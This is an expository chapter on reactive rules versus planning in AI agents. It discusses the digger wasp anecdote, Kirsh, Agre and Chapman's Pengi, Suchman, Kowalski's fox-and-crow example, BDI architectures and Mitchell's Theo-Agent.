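*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the verdict can depend on how someone draws the causal model. The method finds an agent only if the model includes mechanism variables, which stand for the rules by which the ordinary variables behave. A modeller can describe essentially the same situation with or without them. The paper also notes that the method is theoretical and can't be applied in practice. These problems are serious for an automatic test for agents, but they matter less for the parcel robot, because it is clear who wrote its rules and what would have led them to write different ones.

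An agent with selected rules can adapt only as fast as the process that selects them. A programmer might fix the parcel robot in an afternoon. Evolution takes many generations, and it can only select rules for circumstances that have come up often enough to affect survival. An animal should therefore behave sensibly in the situations its ancestors commonly faced, but might behave very oddly in others.

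### The digger wasp

The standard example of such odd behaviour is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She leaves it there, goes inside for what looks like an inspection, comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In the usual version of the story she does this forty times and never learns to pull the cricket straight in.

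A short list of ordered rules would produce this loop. Suppose the wasp follows the first of these rules that applies. If the cricket is at the entrance and she has just inspected the burrow, she drags it in. If the cricket is at the entrance and she hasn't just inspected the burrow, she inspects it. Otherwise, she fetches the cricket. If she has to inspect again after each fetch, she will repeat the cycle as long as someone keeps moving the cricket.

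Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that real wasps are much less consistent. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also found a colony of the same species that began dragging the cricket straight in after a few attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American species, and their wasp gave up the inspection after four displacements on two of the days and after seven on another. A 1931 popular science book included both Fabre's result and theirs. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who appears to have taken the story from that book, left out the Peckhams' result, and cognitive scientists copied his version for decades. Keijzer lists a 2002 book by Brooks among the works that repeat it.

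Jane Brockmann published the most systematic version of the test in 1985. She put the prey in 15 positions around the entrance, in random order, for each of 31 wasps. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times. Ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in from one of the new positions, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

The repetition may also be more sensible than it looks. Brockmann found six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes out, so the situation can arise without an experimenter. She thought that returning the prey to its place and going in again was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some of them use the visit to turn around inside the burrow as well as to inspect it. To skip the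 visit, these wasps would have to learn to turn around somewhere else.

So the wasp remains a good example of rules selected for their outcomes, even though it is a poor example of an animal trapped by a rigid program. A wasp that breaks the loop isn't necessarily planning. She may be following a rule that weakens with each use until another takes over, and differences in how fast it weakens could explain why some wasps stop after three visits and others after twenty. Teschner made one observation, of a single wasp, that is harder to explain this way. The wasp's caterpillar slid down a steep slope six times before she could grab it, and on the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle and braked it with her legs while she turned.

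Gerard Baerends's work in the 1930s provides stronger evidence against the idea that wasps are purely reactive. The wasps he studied look after several nests at once. After inspecting a nest once, a wasp adjusted how many caterpillars she brought to it for the rest of that day and even the next. She must have stored some information about the nest, because she could not see inside it while hunting.

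### What concepts make possible

Kirsh bases his reply to Brooks on the fact that human beings act on things they cannot currently perceive far more often than wasps do. He accepts that agents can do a surprising amount without reasoning. He calls an activity *situation-determined* if an agent can tell what to do from what it can perceive at the time. A jigsaw puzzle comes close, because a player can see or test whether a piece fits, and a correctly placed piece never gets in the way of another. In the Sussman anomaly, by contrast, putting block B on block C looks like progress but makes the rest of the job harder.

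Kirsh lists several kinds of activity that are not situation-determined. People predict what others will do, take precautions against dangers they cannot yet perceive, follow recipes and advice, solve problems such as how to make room for a pot in a full refrigerator, and do creative things such as talking and playing music. Even when making tea for guests, where pouring and stirring may need only simple control systems, someone has to work out how many cups to bring and how to arrange them on the tray so that they reach the parlour intact.

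He thinks these activities require concepts. To have the concept of red, for example, an agent must be able to recognise what red things have in common and to consider that other things, such as apples or paint, might be red too. Concepts let an agent use information that does not come from its own point of view. If someone hears that a friend has broken his legs in a car accident, they will expect to see him on crutches and can recognise him from a distance. A rule that links a particular appearance to a particular action gives an agent no way to use this news.

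Concepts also help agents to generalise. A robot that finds cola cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circle has learned nothing that helps it find coffee cups. Kirsh wrote that researchers knew of no way to make the similarities between such objects easy to notice except through representations. Neural networks can now learn from examples to recognise and grasp unfamiliar objects. They do this by forming internal representations, which supports Kirsh's point in an unexpected way, since these are not the symbolic representations that Brooks was attacking.

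An agent with many desires also has to choose among them. Kirsh imagines a simple robot that opens the refrigerator and takes whatever satisfies its strongest current desire. This works for hunger and thirst. But a person may turn down an unappealing breakfast in return for a voucher for a five-course lunch, which requires comparing the food in front of them with a meal that isn't there.

Kirsh's point about failure applies to the parcel robot and its empty hook. A radio repairer begins with standard fixes, which could be written as a list of rules. If none works, the repairer reasons about what inside the radio could be causing the fault and chooses the next test accordingly. The same symptom can need different repairs, so a rule that links the symptom to an action isn't enough. A designer could add more rules, but would have to work out all the possible faults in advance.

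Most of this supports the need for memory and concepts more than the need for planning. Kirsh himself says that recalling similar cases, taking advice and reasoning by analogy do not depend on a detailed world model. A robot could look up what worked last time without predicting anything. However, his examples of taking precautions and arranging the tea tray do involve looking ahead, as does the choice of lunch over breakfast.

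Brooks's strongest answer is that an agent that has to search its memory and reason may respond too late. Kirsh grants that this is an empirical question, but points out that speakers choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second, and that concepts must be involved somehow. He also doubts that anyone can settle the matter by asking whether 97% of human activity is free of concepts, the figure he uses for Brooks's claim. The answer depends on how one counts abilities, and language has allowed people to invent and teach an enormous number of new ones.

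## The objection that most human activity is routine

Kirsh took his examples against Brooks from ordinary life, such as making tea and following recipes. Philip Agre, a graduate student in the same laboratory as Brooks, studied ordinary life and drew nearly the opposite lesson. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, argues that activities like making breakfast and walking into town are almost wholly routine, and that AI researchers had misunderstood them by treating them as the product of plans. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

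1. Most human activity is routine.
2. People do not produce routine activity by constructing plans and executing them.
3. Planning is therefore a poor general model of how agents act.

Agre was attacking a particular idea of a plan, which he traces to a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* holds that a plan controls the order of an organism's operations much as a program controls a computer. If "planning" means constructing and running such programs, the conclusion follows fairly directly, but it doesn't imply that people act without considering outcomes. Someone who pours tea slowly because a fast pour would splash has considered an outcome without having a program for pouring.

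Agre allows that people use plans and that improvised action can involve ideas about the future. He doesn't make the stronger claim that people in the middle of a routine ignore outcomes, which would count against planning of any kind. Psychologists have measured how often people act from habit and tested whether habits respond to outcomes, but Agre doesn't base his argument on either kind of evidence.

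He also needs a reason to extend his claim from people to agents in general. He argues that human activity is probably organised as it is for good reasons, and that those reasons should apply to robots too. This is plausible for a robot in a kitchen, but less so for a machine whose speed and senses are very different from ours.

### What counts as a routine

Agre uses "routine" to mean a frequently repeated pattern of interaction between an agent and its surroundings, rather than a procedure stored in the agent's head. A driver may weave down a street the same way every day because the potholes are always in the same places, without intending to repeat the pattern.

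On this definition, planners have routines too. The searching robot in the parcel errand works out its route afresh every morning, but it delivers the parcel the same way each time because nothing has changed. Agre remarks that routines need no more explanation than determinism, since the same creature in the same situation will do the same thing. So even if nearly all human activity is routine, this alone is no evidence that people act without plans. Agre needs separate evidence for that premise, and he looks for it in the details of everyday activity.

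He noticed that routines change without anyone deciding to change them. When he began sorting a stack of records by artist, he kept his eyes on each record until he had picked it up, and then looked for its place in the sorted stack. After a while, he found that he was reading the next artist's name as soon as he had put the last record away. By the time he picked up the record, he was already looking at the sorted stack.

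People also change course all the time. Agre once went upstairs to see a colleague and decided on the way to stop at the bathroom opposite her office. He headed for the office first, so as not to miss her, but saw that she was on the phone and went to the bathroom instead. A defender of planning could add "the person is on the phone" to the list of reasons for cancelling a plan. Agre accepts this, but points out that almost anything could belong on that list, so the agent would have to reconsider its plan at very short intervals. (His story also involves a prediction. He recalls thinking that he was less likely to miss her while she stayed on the phone.)

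Agre lists twenty things that are rarely worth predicting, such as where the chalk is on a blackboard's tray and which slots in a half-full carton contain eggs. It is easier to look when the time comes. He thinks most trouble is harmless because it can be dealt with when it happens. When he was ill and wanted light in a dark hallway, he turned off the light in his own room by mistake, then turned it back on. But he accepts that some trouble kills people, and that cultures go out of their way to warn their members about dangers that are hard to foresee.

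These are anecdotes, mostly about one person's life, and Agre says they can't compel anyone to accept his interpretation. They make it believable that people adjust their actions from moment to moment. They are much weaker evidence about what people predict while doing so, because someone who looks ahead quickly and without effort may not remember doing it.

### Running arguments

Agre wrote a program to show how an agent could keep redeciding what to do without reasoning from scratch each time. Its rules propose actions, and the program takes any proposed action unless a rule successfully objects to it. An objection is also a proposal, so other rules can object to it. In a simulated world of blocks, one rule might propose moving the hand left, and another might object that this would bump a tower. If no rule successfully objects to that objection, the hand does not move left. Agre calls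 this continually updated debate a *running argument*.

Applying the rules takes time, so the program records each conclusion and the reasons for it in a logic circuit. In one of Agre's examples, a shepherd rings warning bells when he sees a wolf. On Monday, the program matches its rule to the situation, derives the conclusion and adds a gate that connects seeing the wolf to ringing the bells. When the wolf returns on Tuesday, the gate produces the conclusion at once. The circuit records only the reasons that the conclusion depended on. A camper who works out how to flip a pancake among mosquitoes can therefore use the same reasoning at home, because it did not depend on the mosquitoes.

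Most of the argument stays the same from one moment to the next, so the agent needs to update only the parts affected by a change. Agre describes running arguments as what remains of repeated planning when the interval between planning steps shrinks to zero. By that description, running arguments differ less from planning than he suggests. The objection about the tower concerns an outcome, although the programmer may have predicted that outcome when writing the rule.

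Agre also does not explain where new thoughts come from. He calls their origin the "source" and says only that it adds to the circuit infrequently and is probably very simple. This is a large gap in an argument against planning, because the source could be a planner. Three years earlier, Agre (1985) had suggested that people improve a routine by building a model of some pattern in it, which helps them form a better-informed plan of attack. On that account, planning would help shape routines even if people rarely planned while carrying them out.

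### Four objections to plans as programs

Agre worked closely with David Chapman, who had written the planner TWEAK. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes the usual design as a smart planner and a dumb executive. The planner writes the plan, and the executive carries it out exactly. If something goes wrong, the executive stops and returns control to the planner.

They object that constructing such plans is computationally intractable, and they cite Chapman's complexity proofs, which later planners such as UCPOP got around.

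The world also changes while an executive is following its plan. If someone is about to go through the kitchen door to fetch a pen, the door might be closed, or there might be another pen on a desk just outside. The planner can include a branch for the closed door if it anticipates that case, but an enormous range of things could count as opportunities, like the pen on the desk. When a plan stops being sensible, often no precondition has failed. Putting your trousers on over your shoes is usually a bad idea, but it may not violate any precondition. Agre and Chapman compare a system that replans only after a failure to a driver who waits for the car to hit something before changing direction.

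A dumb executive also needs plans that are far too detailed. A library of smaller plans, each guaranteed to produce a certain result, would let the planner ignore what happens inside them, but these plans would be very hard to write because they would have to work in any circumstances. An executive that could fill in details itself would do better, because it can observe how things have turned out.

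Finally, the executive has to connect the words of the plan with the things in front of it. A plan to put block A on block B is useless to a robot that can't tell which block is A. Identifying objects would be easy if each had a bar code, but finding the right suitcase at an airport or the right turn on a highway can require a lot of knowledge. Agre and Chapman think that much of the work of using a plan is working out how it applies to the current situation.

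The objections about change, detail and reference are good reasons not to separate a sophisticated planner from an executive with little knowledge, but they don't justify giving up prediction. An agent could look a few steps ahead, act, check the result and look ahead again, leaving the details to skills that need no plan. An agent can recognize the pen on the desk as an opportunity only if it knows what it wanted from the kitchen and that the nearer pen will do.

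### Directions to the subway

Agre and Chapman propose instead that a plan is like a communication, which the person using it has to interpret. They tested this with directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions were to turn left out of the door, go to the end of the street, cross straight over Essex, go left up the hill, and take the first right, after which the station would be on the left. Three people who didn't know the area used them and found the station without difficulty.

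A program would need much more than these directions. They leave out a fence to get around and a second street to cross. No sign near the crossing identified Essex Street, which bothered the subjects but didn't stop them. "The hill" works as a description because a person at that corner can see only one hill in that direction. The walker must not mistake a driveway, or the parking lot before the first right, for the turning. The directions also assume that people will have the sense to disobey them if the street is full of slush or dangerous-looking people.

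In a related study, Agre and Chapman filmed people playing arcade games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left immediately. The doorway might still be some way ahead, or a monster might be hiding on the right, in which case the player turned right, killed it and turned back. Nobody treated this as disobedience. When there was no left turn and turning right was obviously correct, players sometimes turned right, assuming their partner had mixed up the words.

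Agre and Chapman conclude that a plan is one resource among others for deciding what to do, like a string tied around a finger. They also suggest that people learn to make plans by using language in shared activities, and that using one's own plan is much like following someone else's instructions. The subway test supports their account of how people use directions but doesn't show how people make them. Agre had to know which turns would bring a stranger to the station before he could leave out the fence, so whoever writes the directions may still do a good deal of planning.

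### Pengi

The circuits in Agre's earlier program were seriously limited because they had no variables, so a general rule about French philosophers would need a separate piece of circuit for each philosopher. Agre and Chapman approached this problem with a program that plays a video game. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presents it as a program whose behaviour looks planned, although it has no explicit model of the world.

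The game, Pengo, takes place in a maze of ice cubes. The player controls a penguin, which bees try to kill by stinging it or kicking ice cubes at it. The penguin can kill a bee only by kicking an ice cube at it. A cube slides in a straight line, vertically or horizontally, and stops if it hits another cube. The bees often change direction, so a player who rigidly follows a plan tends to lose.

A conventional program would give every bee its own name, such as BEE-34, and record its location. Pengi instead identifies things by their relation to the player and their role in what the player is doing, as in "the bee I am chasing". This can be BEE-34 at one moment and BEE-35 at the next, so the same circuitry works for both. Agre calls this *deictic representation*, from the linguistic term for words like "this" and "here" whose reference depends on the situation.

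Pengi finds these entities with *visual routines*, which are sequences of simple operations on the screen image. It can check, for example, whether two things are in line or whether anything lies between them. Suppose the penguin has just kicked an ice cube. A marker follows the moving cube, and another operation starts at the marker, moves in the direction of travel and puts a second marker on the first thing it meets, which is "the ice cube that the ice cube I just kicked will collide with".

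The circuit that chooses Pengi's actions has no memory of its own, so its outputs depend only on its current inputs, though the visual markers keep track of a few things on the screen. Even so, Pengi can carry out a manoeuvre that takes two kicks. For example, a bee may not be in line with any ice cube, but one cube, which Agre and Chapman call the projectile, could slide right until it hit another cube and stopped directly above the bee. A planner might produce four steps: go to the left side of the projectile, kick it, go to its top, and kick it again. Pengi gets the same result by responding to what is on the screen.

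| What the visual routines find | What the penguin does |
|---|---|
| A cube next to the penguin is in line with a bee, with no cube between them | Kicks the cube at the bee |
| A cube near the penguin is in line with a bee | Moves towards the cube |
| No cube is in line with a bee, but a kick would bring one into line by sliding it against another | Goes to that cube to kick it into place |

The penguin begins in the situation in the bottom row. After the first kick, the cube is in line with the bee, so the penguin moves around to the top of the cube and kicks it. The planner's executive makes this final kick because it has reached step four, but Pengi makes it because the cube is now in line with the bee. If the bee flies away, Pengi responds to the new situation without having to cancel a plan, and it can switch targets if a better one appears.

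These responses have much the same structure as Nilsson's ordered rules for the parcel robot. Like Nilsson's programmers, the designers also did much of the looking ahead themselves. They imagined common patterns of play, including the two-kick trick, and then wired the circuit accordingly. Pengi also combined its patterns in useful ways they had not anticipated. Spector's lecture notes, *Situated Activity*, give a simpler case of a pattern that no rule contains. If one rule is to run away when chased and another is to kick through any wall in the way, the penguin will alternate between running and kicking, although neither rule includes any repetition.

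Agre reported that Pengi won from time to time and played slightly better than he did. It also did silly things in situations its designers had not yet wired it for.

### What Pengi's designers did not claim

Readers sometimes took Pengi as proof that complex activity needs no anticipation. James Firby, a researcher on reactive planning, attributed this view to Agre and Chapman in 1987, and they corrected him in a footnote the following year. Pengi's visual routines look for arrangements that predict what will happen, though Pengi does not simulate sequences of actions. For example, the route from a moving cube to the first obstacle predicts where the cube will stop.

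Pengi therefore has fragments of a world model built into its procedures for looking at the screen. These fragments cover only what its designers thought the player would need. If cubes started to bounce off each other instead of stopping, the designers would have to rewire Pengi.

Agre and Chapman also say that Pengi has concrete goals, such as killing certain bees and getting next to useful ice cubes. They present it as a study of only some aspects of improvised activity. Pengi can always see the whole board, whereas a person making breakfast has to remember what is in the cupboard. They add that most activities are less hectic than Pengo and involve more complicated goals.

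Agre and Chapman state that many other activities require plans. They suggest that if Pengo got harder, Pengi might sometimes have to consult a plan for a tricky situation, perhaps written in something like ordinary language. Chapman took a stronger position in a later exchange about the size of rule sets, where he wrote that plans are not necessary, or necessarily useful, in activity. The more moderate version seems easier to defend, because a single example like Pengi is enough to show that an agent can sometimes act in an organised way without a plan, but not how much of human life works like Pengo.

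### Suchman and the reply from symbolic AI

Agre and Chapman took much of their view of plans from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman 1987) begins with Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two ways of navigating at sea. In Gladwin's account, a European navigator charts a course in advance and relates every move to it. A navigator from the Pacific islands of Truk starts with a destination and responds to the wind, waves and stars along the way. He can point to his destination at any time, but may be unable to describe his course.

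Suchman argues that all purposeful action, including that of Europeans with charts, is to some extent like the Trukese navigator's. A plan can help people prepare for action and explain it afterwards, but it doesn't determine exactly what they do. She studied people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system, which inferred what they were doing by matching their actions to a stored plan. The system could detect only actions that affected the machine, such as pressing a button, and not the conversations in which people puzzled over its instructions. So when they misunderstood an instruction, it could misinterpret what they did next.

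Suchman's Trukese navigator illustrates the difference between the two claims about routine. He has no charted course to follow, but he cares very much where his actions will take him.

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, a co-creator of the General Problem Solver, answered this line of work in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993), arguing that the programs its supporters admired were themselves symbolic. They defined a symbol as a pattern that denotes something, so a signal in Pengi's circuit that stands for "the bee I am chasing is running away" counts as a symbol. They also argued that existing symbolic programs could cope with fast-changing environments, and they doubted that systems like Pengi could be extended to complex tasks.

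Agre, Suchman and several others replied in the same journal. James Greeno and Joyce Moore wanted to reserve the word "symbol" for things that an agent interprets as standing for something else, which would exclude many of the signals that guide skilled movement. Agre had made a related complaint in his thesis, where he wrote that any human activity can be seen as planning if one looks at it in the right way. A definition of "symbol" that covers every signal carrying information is too broad in the same way, since it would arguably include the metal strip in a thermostat, whose bend indicates the room's temperature.

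If denoting something is enough to be a symbol, Vera and Simon are right that Pengi uses symbols, and Agre calls its signals representational tokens. But these tokens have no internal parts, so nothing in the token for "the cup I am drinking from is empty" shows that it concerns the same cup as the token for "the cup I am drinking from is within reach". Traditional symbolic programs depend on representations with shared parts, which let one general rule apply to many objects.

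A system can use symbols without planning, so the dispute about symbols has little bearing on whether people carry out routine activities by executing plans. Vera and Simon's doubt about complex tasks matters more. Pengi's designers had to foresee which arrangements of bees and ice cubes the program should look for, and the designers of an agent with a wider range of goals would have to foresee many more arrangements.

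## The case for combining plans and reactive rules

Agre and Chapman left some room for plans. Many other researchers tried to build agents that use reactive rules for whatever is urgent or familiar and planning for the rest.

Kowalski and Sadri (1996), in *Towards a unified agent architecture that combines rationality with reactivity*, identify two main differences between traditional planners and reactive agents. First, they store their knowledge in different forms. Second, a traditional planner continues until it has a complete plan, however long that takes, whereas a reactive agent has to respond within a small fixed time. A combined agent therefore needs a form of knowledge that works for both planning and reacting, and a way to interrupt its planning without losing the work.

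### Rules that create goals

Robert Kowalski, a computer scientist at Imperial College London who helped develop logic programming, treats a reactive rule as a kind of goal. In his draft book chapter *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More*, he distinguishes achievement goals, which concern some future state, from *maintenance goals*, which have the form "if this happens, bring that about" and stay in force indefinitely. If "that" is an action the agent can perform at once, the maintenance goal is an ordinary reactive rule. But "that" can also be a state the agent still has to work out how to reach.

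Kowalski's agents repeat a cycle in which they observe, think, decide and act. When an observation matches the condition of a maintenance goal, the agent reasons forward to a new achievement goal, then backward from that goal to a list of actions.

Kowalski's main example is Aesop's fable of the fox and the crow. The crow is in a tree with some cheese in its beak, and the fox is on the ground below. She has the maintenance goal "if I become hungry, I have food and I eat it". She believes that an animal has an object if it is near the object and picks it up, that she will be near the cheese if the crow has it and sings, and that the crow will sing if she praises it. Kowalski gives her time for only one step of reasoning in each cycle.

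| Cycle | What the fox observes | What she works out | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is hungry | She must have food and eat it | Nothing |
| 2 | Nothing new | She must be near food, pick it up and eat it | Nothing |
| 3 | The crow has cheese | She will be near the cheese if the crow sings | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing new | The crow must sing, and she must pick up the cheese and eat it | Nothing |
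| 5 | Nothing new | She must praise the crow, pick up the cheese and eat it | Praises the crow |
| 6 | She has praised the crow | Two actions remain | Tries to pick up the cheese |
| 7 | She has failed to pick it up | Nothing | Tries again |
| 8 | She has picked it up | One action remains | Eats the cheese |
| 9 | She has eaten it | The goal is met until she is next hungry | Nothing |

The fox begins with the goal of having food, and the cheese enters her plan only in the fourth cycle. In the third cycle she could have kept reasoning backward, but Kowalski thinks an agent should normally deal with new observations first, in case they involve an emergency or a passing opportunity. Agre and Chapman's complaint about missed opportunities, such as the pen on the nearby desk, applies less to an agent that compares each observation with what it wants.

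Kowalski admits a weakness in the cycle. The fox checks whether each action succeeded, but not whether it had the effect she wanted. If the crow kept quiet after she praised it, she would keep trying to pick up cheese that was still in its beak, at least until the time allowed ran out. The five-rule parcel robot has a similar problem when it keeps reaching for a key that someone has taken.

An agent can also use its beliefs to check a reaction before carrying it out. In *The Fox and the Crow*, another of Kowalski's chapters, the crow sings as soon as the fox praises it. A more intelligent crow with the fox's beliefs would reason forward from singing, predict that the cheese would fall and the fox would take it, and stay silent. It could keep its habit of responding to praise and suppress the response this time.

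To limit reasoning time, Kowalski and Sadri have the agent perform a fixed number of reasoning steps in each cycle, store any unfinished reasoning, and resume it after the agent has acted and observed again. A simple reaction may need only a step or two, while long backward reasoning can take many cycles. This guarantees that the agent will keep observing its surroundings, but not that it will have worked out anything useful by the time it needs to act.

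### Plans that limit what an agent reconsiders

An agent that keeps observing could also keep reopening the question of what to do. The philosopher Michael Bratman and the AI researchers David Israel and Martha Pollack argued in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) that plans are valuable partly because they prevent this. (Martha Pollack is not the John Pollock who wrote about feeding the cat.)

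Bratman, Israel and Pollack argue that a plan gives an agent problems to solve and also rules out options that conflict with it. Someone who has decided to take the nine o'clock train to a meeting has to work out how to get to the station. If a friend then suggests breakfast at nine, the traveller can decline without comparing the value of breakfast with the value of the meeting. They call this quick check for conflicts a filter. They add an override, which lets the agent consider a conflicting option anyway if it seems important enough. If the friend were in hospital, for example, a visit would probably be important enough to consider.

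These checks save time only if they are much faster than full deliberation, so they will sometimes be wrong. An agent whose override is too sensitive will often stop to think and then carry on as before, while one whose override isn't sensitive enough will miss good opportunities. Bratman, Israel and Pollack accept some of these errors, because a policy that works well over time may still give a poor result on a particular occasion.

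This conception of a plan differs from the one Agre attacked. Such a plan can leave most details open, and its main purpose is to narrow down what the agent thinks about.

### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Software based on these ideas is called belief-desire-intention (BDI) software. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky presented the Procedural Reasoning System in 1987, and Pollock describes it as the first working architecture of this type.

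Programmers give such an agent a library of plans, each with a trigger, a context and a body. For the parcel robot, the trigger might be the goal of getting a parcel into a room, the context might be that the door is locked, and the body would be a sequence of actions and subgoals such as "have the key". The robot chooses a plan for each subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal, so it can choose one that suits the circumstances at that point.

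Kaelbling, in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (1988), objected that what Georgeff and Lansky called reactive planning was not planning, because the system only interpreted plans that people had written. This objection seems right for an agent that selects a plan because its trigger and context match, without predicting what will follow. Some later BDI systems, such as CANPlan, can also look ahead.

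BDI agents usually react to their surroundings through plans triggered by events instead of goals. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, give the example of a plan for making tea that starts when the agent is thirsty. The goal of having tea exists only in the programmer's mind, so the agent has no record of why it is making tea. The agent also can't use the plan when it isn't thirsty but a guest wants a cup.

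Bordini and Hübner's team propose giving every plan an explicit goal and putting reactive rules inside the plans they serve. The parcel robot's rule for unlocking the door if someone locks it again would then apply only during the delivery. A plan can also include a condition that shows its goal has been achieved. The program checks these conditions in every cycle and drops any plan it no longer needs.

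A test of the idea used a standard procedure for assigning work. One agent announces a job to eleven others, collects their offers and refusals, and awards the job when everyone has replied or four seconds have passed. In a conventional BDI program, the rules for handling replies were active from the start, so the agent wasted time considering them while it was still sending announcements. These rules could also make it award the same job twice, so the program needed another check. In the new version, the rules applied only while the agent was waiting for replies.

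The new version was faster in both programming languages that Bordini and colleagues extended, though they warn that the gain in one might be specific to this task. They consider the explicit connection between each reaction and its goal more important than the speedup. If a reaction stops working, the agent can use that connection to look for another way to achieve the goal.

A BDI agent keeps its goals, plans and reactions in one program. Many robot builders have instead divided them into three layers. The bottom layer continuously runs skills such as grasping, tracking an object and avoiding obstacles. A middle layer chooses and sequences these skills, and a planner at the top works out longer courses of action. The middle layer often uses stored *reactive plans*. *Reactive Plans and Three-Layer Architectures* explains that each of these plans works in many different circumstances, and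 that the agent can pick one that suits its present goal and surroundings instead of doing the computation-heavy search needed to build a plan on demand.

Each of Brooks's layers produced a complete behaviour, but the top layer in this design can't move the robot without the layers below it. The advantage is that the planner can spend a minute computing a plan while the lower layers keep the robot from bumping into anyone. However, the layers represent the world differently, so the planner's model may still list a door as unlocked after the skill for opening it has failed. The designer has to decide which failures the lower layers report and how the planner should interpret them.

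### Turning plans into rules

An agent may not need to repeat reasoning it has already done. Kowalski gives the example of a passenger on the London Underground whose goal is to get help in an emergency. The passenger believes that alerting the driver will get help and that pressing the alarm button will alert the driver. They could reason through these steps when they see a fire, or do so in advance and remember only the rule "if there is an emergency, press the alarm button".

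The rule is faster to apply, but it leaves out the link between pressing the button and getting help. Kowalski points out that the passenger might not realise if something went wrong after they pressed the button, and would find it harder to adapt if a better way of calling for help became available. The passenger could save more time by replacing the emergency rule with separate ones for fires, attacks, illnesses and accidents, but would then have to remember four rules instead of one. Kowalski recommends keeping the original beliefs as well, so that the agent can return to them when a rule fails or circumstances change.

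Kowalski and Sadri note that an agent can't always convert its goals into rules in this way. The method fails if a goal is defined in terms of itself. For example, an agent can reach a distant room by first reaching a room next to it, which it can do by first reaching a room next to that one, and so on. Without a limit on the number of rooms, the list of rules would never be complete.

*Becoming Increasingly Reactive* (Mitchell, 1990) describes a robot that converts its own plans into reactive rules. Its program, Theo-Agent, follows a rule if one applies and otherwise makes a plan. Each time it plans, it stores a new rule that recommends the plan's first action in similar situations. Blythe and Mitchell (1989), in *On Becoming Reactive*, had already used Theo-Agent to learn rules for a simulated blocks world, a simulated thermostat and a mobile robot.

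Mitchell's robot had to look for rubbish bins in a laboratory. It started with no rules and three goals: to approach distant objects, back away from very close ones, and identify whatever was in front of it. Once, its sonar detected an object 41.5 inches away. The robot planned to move forward ten inches twice, which would bring the object within the required 25 inches. It stored a rule for moving forward and took the first step. In the next cycle the rule applied, so the robot took the second step without planning.

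A rule for a distance of exactly 41.5 inches would hardly ever apply again. Theo-Agent therefore constructs an explanation of why the action was right, and includes in the rule only the conditions that the explanation depends on. One of its rules turns the robot towards an unidentified object that is 15 to 25 inches away and more than 5 degrees off centre if the battery reading is above 70. The rule also checks that the forward sonar reading is outside the ranges that would activate the two other goals, so it doesn't need to mention any goals.

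The explanation must also show that the rest of the plan would fail without this action. Otherwise Theo-Agent could learn a rule for waiting, since a robot that waits and then does the right thing still achieves its goal.

In a typical run, the robot took 34.3 seconds to choose an action when it had to plan from scratch. It took 5.5 seconds when it could reuse predictions from the previous cycle, and 0.2 seconds once it had learned suitable rules. It usually learned between five and fifteen rules. Mitchell found that checking r rules took about 80 + 14r milliseconds, which is 0.2 seconds for ten rules but 14 seconds for a thousand. Checking about 2,400 rules would have taken as long as planning from scratch. He thought larger systems would need better ways to index their rules.

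The robot's choices became faster but not more accurate. If its model was wrong about how far a forward move would take it, its rules would contain the same error. Theo-Agent also checks its rules before it plans, so if someone changed its goals, it would presumably keep following rules derived from the old goals until someone removed them.

Kaelbling's programming language Gapps can convert goals into condition–action rules entirely before the robot is switched on. The programmer specifies how each goal reduces to simpler goals, and a compiler turns this into a circuit of rules that always responds within a fixed time. Kaelbling agreed with Agre and Chapman that the vast majority of what an agent does is routine and doesn't need a general planner.

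If the robot has two goals, the compiler pairs each rule for one with each rule for the other and combines their actions if they are compatible. For instance, a robot can drive and talk at the same time. But if it needs a hammer and a saw that are in different rooms, no movement will suit both goals. The programmer has to add a special rule, such as one that makes the robot fetch the nearer tool and keep it while fetching the other.

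Goals can also have priorities. One of Kaelbling's robots has to avoid crashing, get a block into a certain room and avoid bothering people, in that order of importance. It normally pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so it gives up its least important goal and asks someone to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing it. The compiler derives the rules for this from the three goals and their order, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee the sequence.

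The compiler can even do the backward reasoning. Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), applied it to the goal from the Sussman anomaly, a tower with block A on B and B on C, and set a limit of two moves. The compiler worked back from the finished tower and produced five rules. Under one rule, the robot can put A on B if B is on C and nothing is on top of A or B. None of the rules applies to the anomaly's starting position, because that takes three moves to solve. A higher limit would cover it, but this exhaustive planning becomes impractical with a large number of possible states.

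### Deciding when to plan

For larger problems, Kaelbling and Rosenschein suggest running a planner alongside the reactive rules. Suppose a robot has to be in a certain room by a certain time. If the planner has found a route, the robot takes the first step. If it hasn't and time is running out, the robot drives in the general direction of the room. Otherwise it waits. The planner starts over if there is a change in anything its plan depends on, so in the worst case it never finishes and the robot acts entirely by the reactive rules.

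Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledge that it can be hard to decide whether to act on an imperfect plan or spend more time improving it. A critic could say that combining plans and rules only moves the original problem to this decision. If an agent has to plan in order to decide whether to plan, it faces the same decision again, without end. A fixed rule for when to plan would stop the regress, but whoever wrote the rule would have to foresee the situations in which planning is worthwhile.

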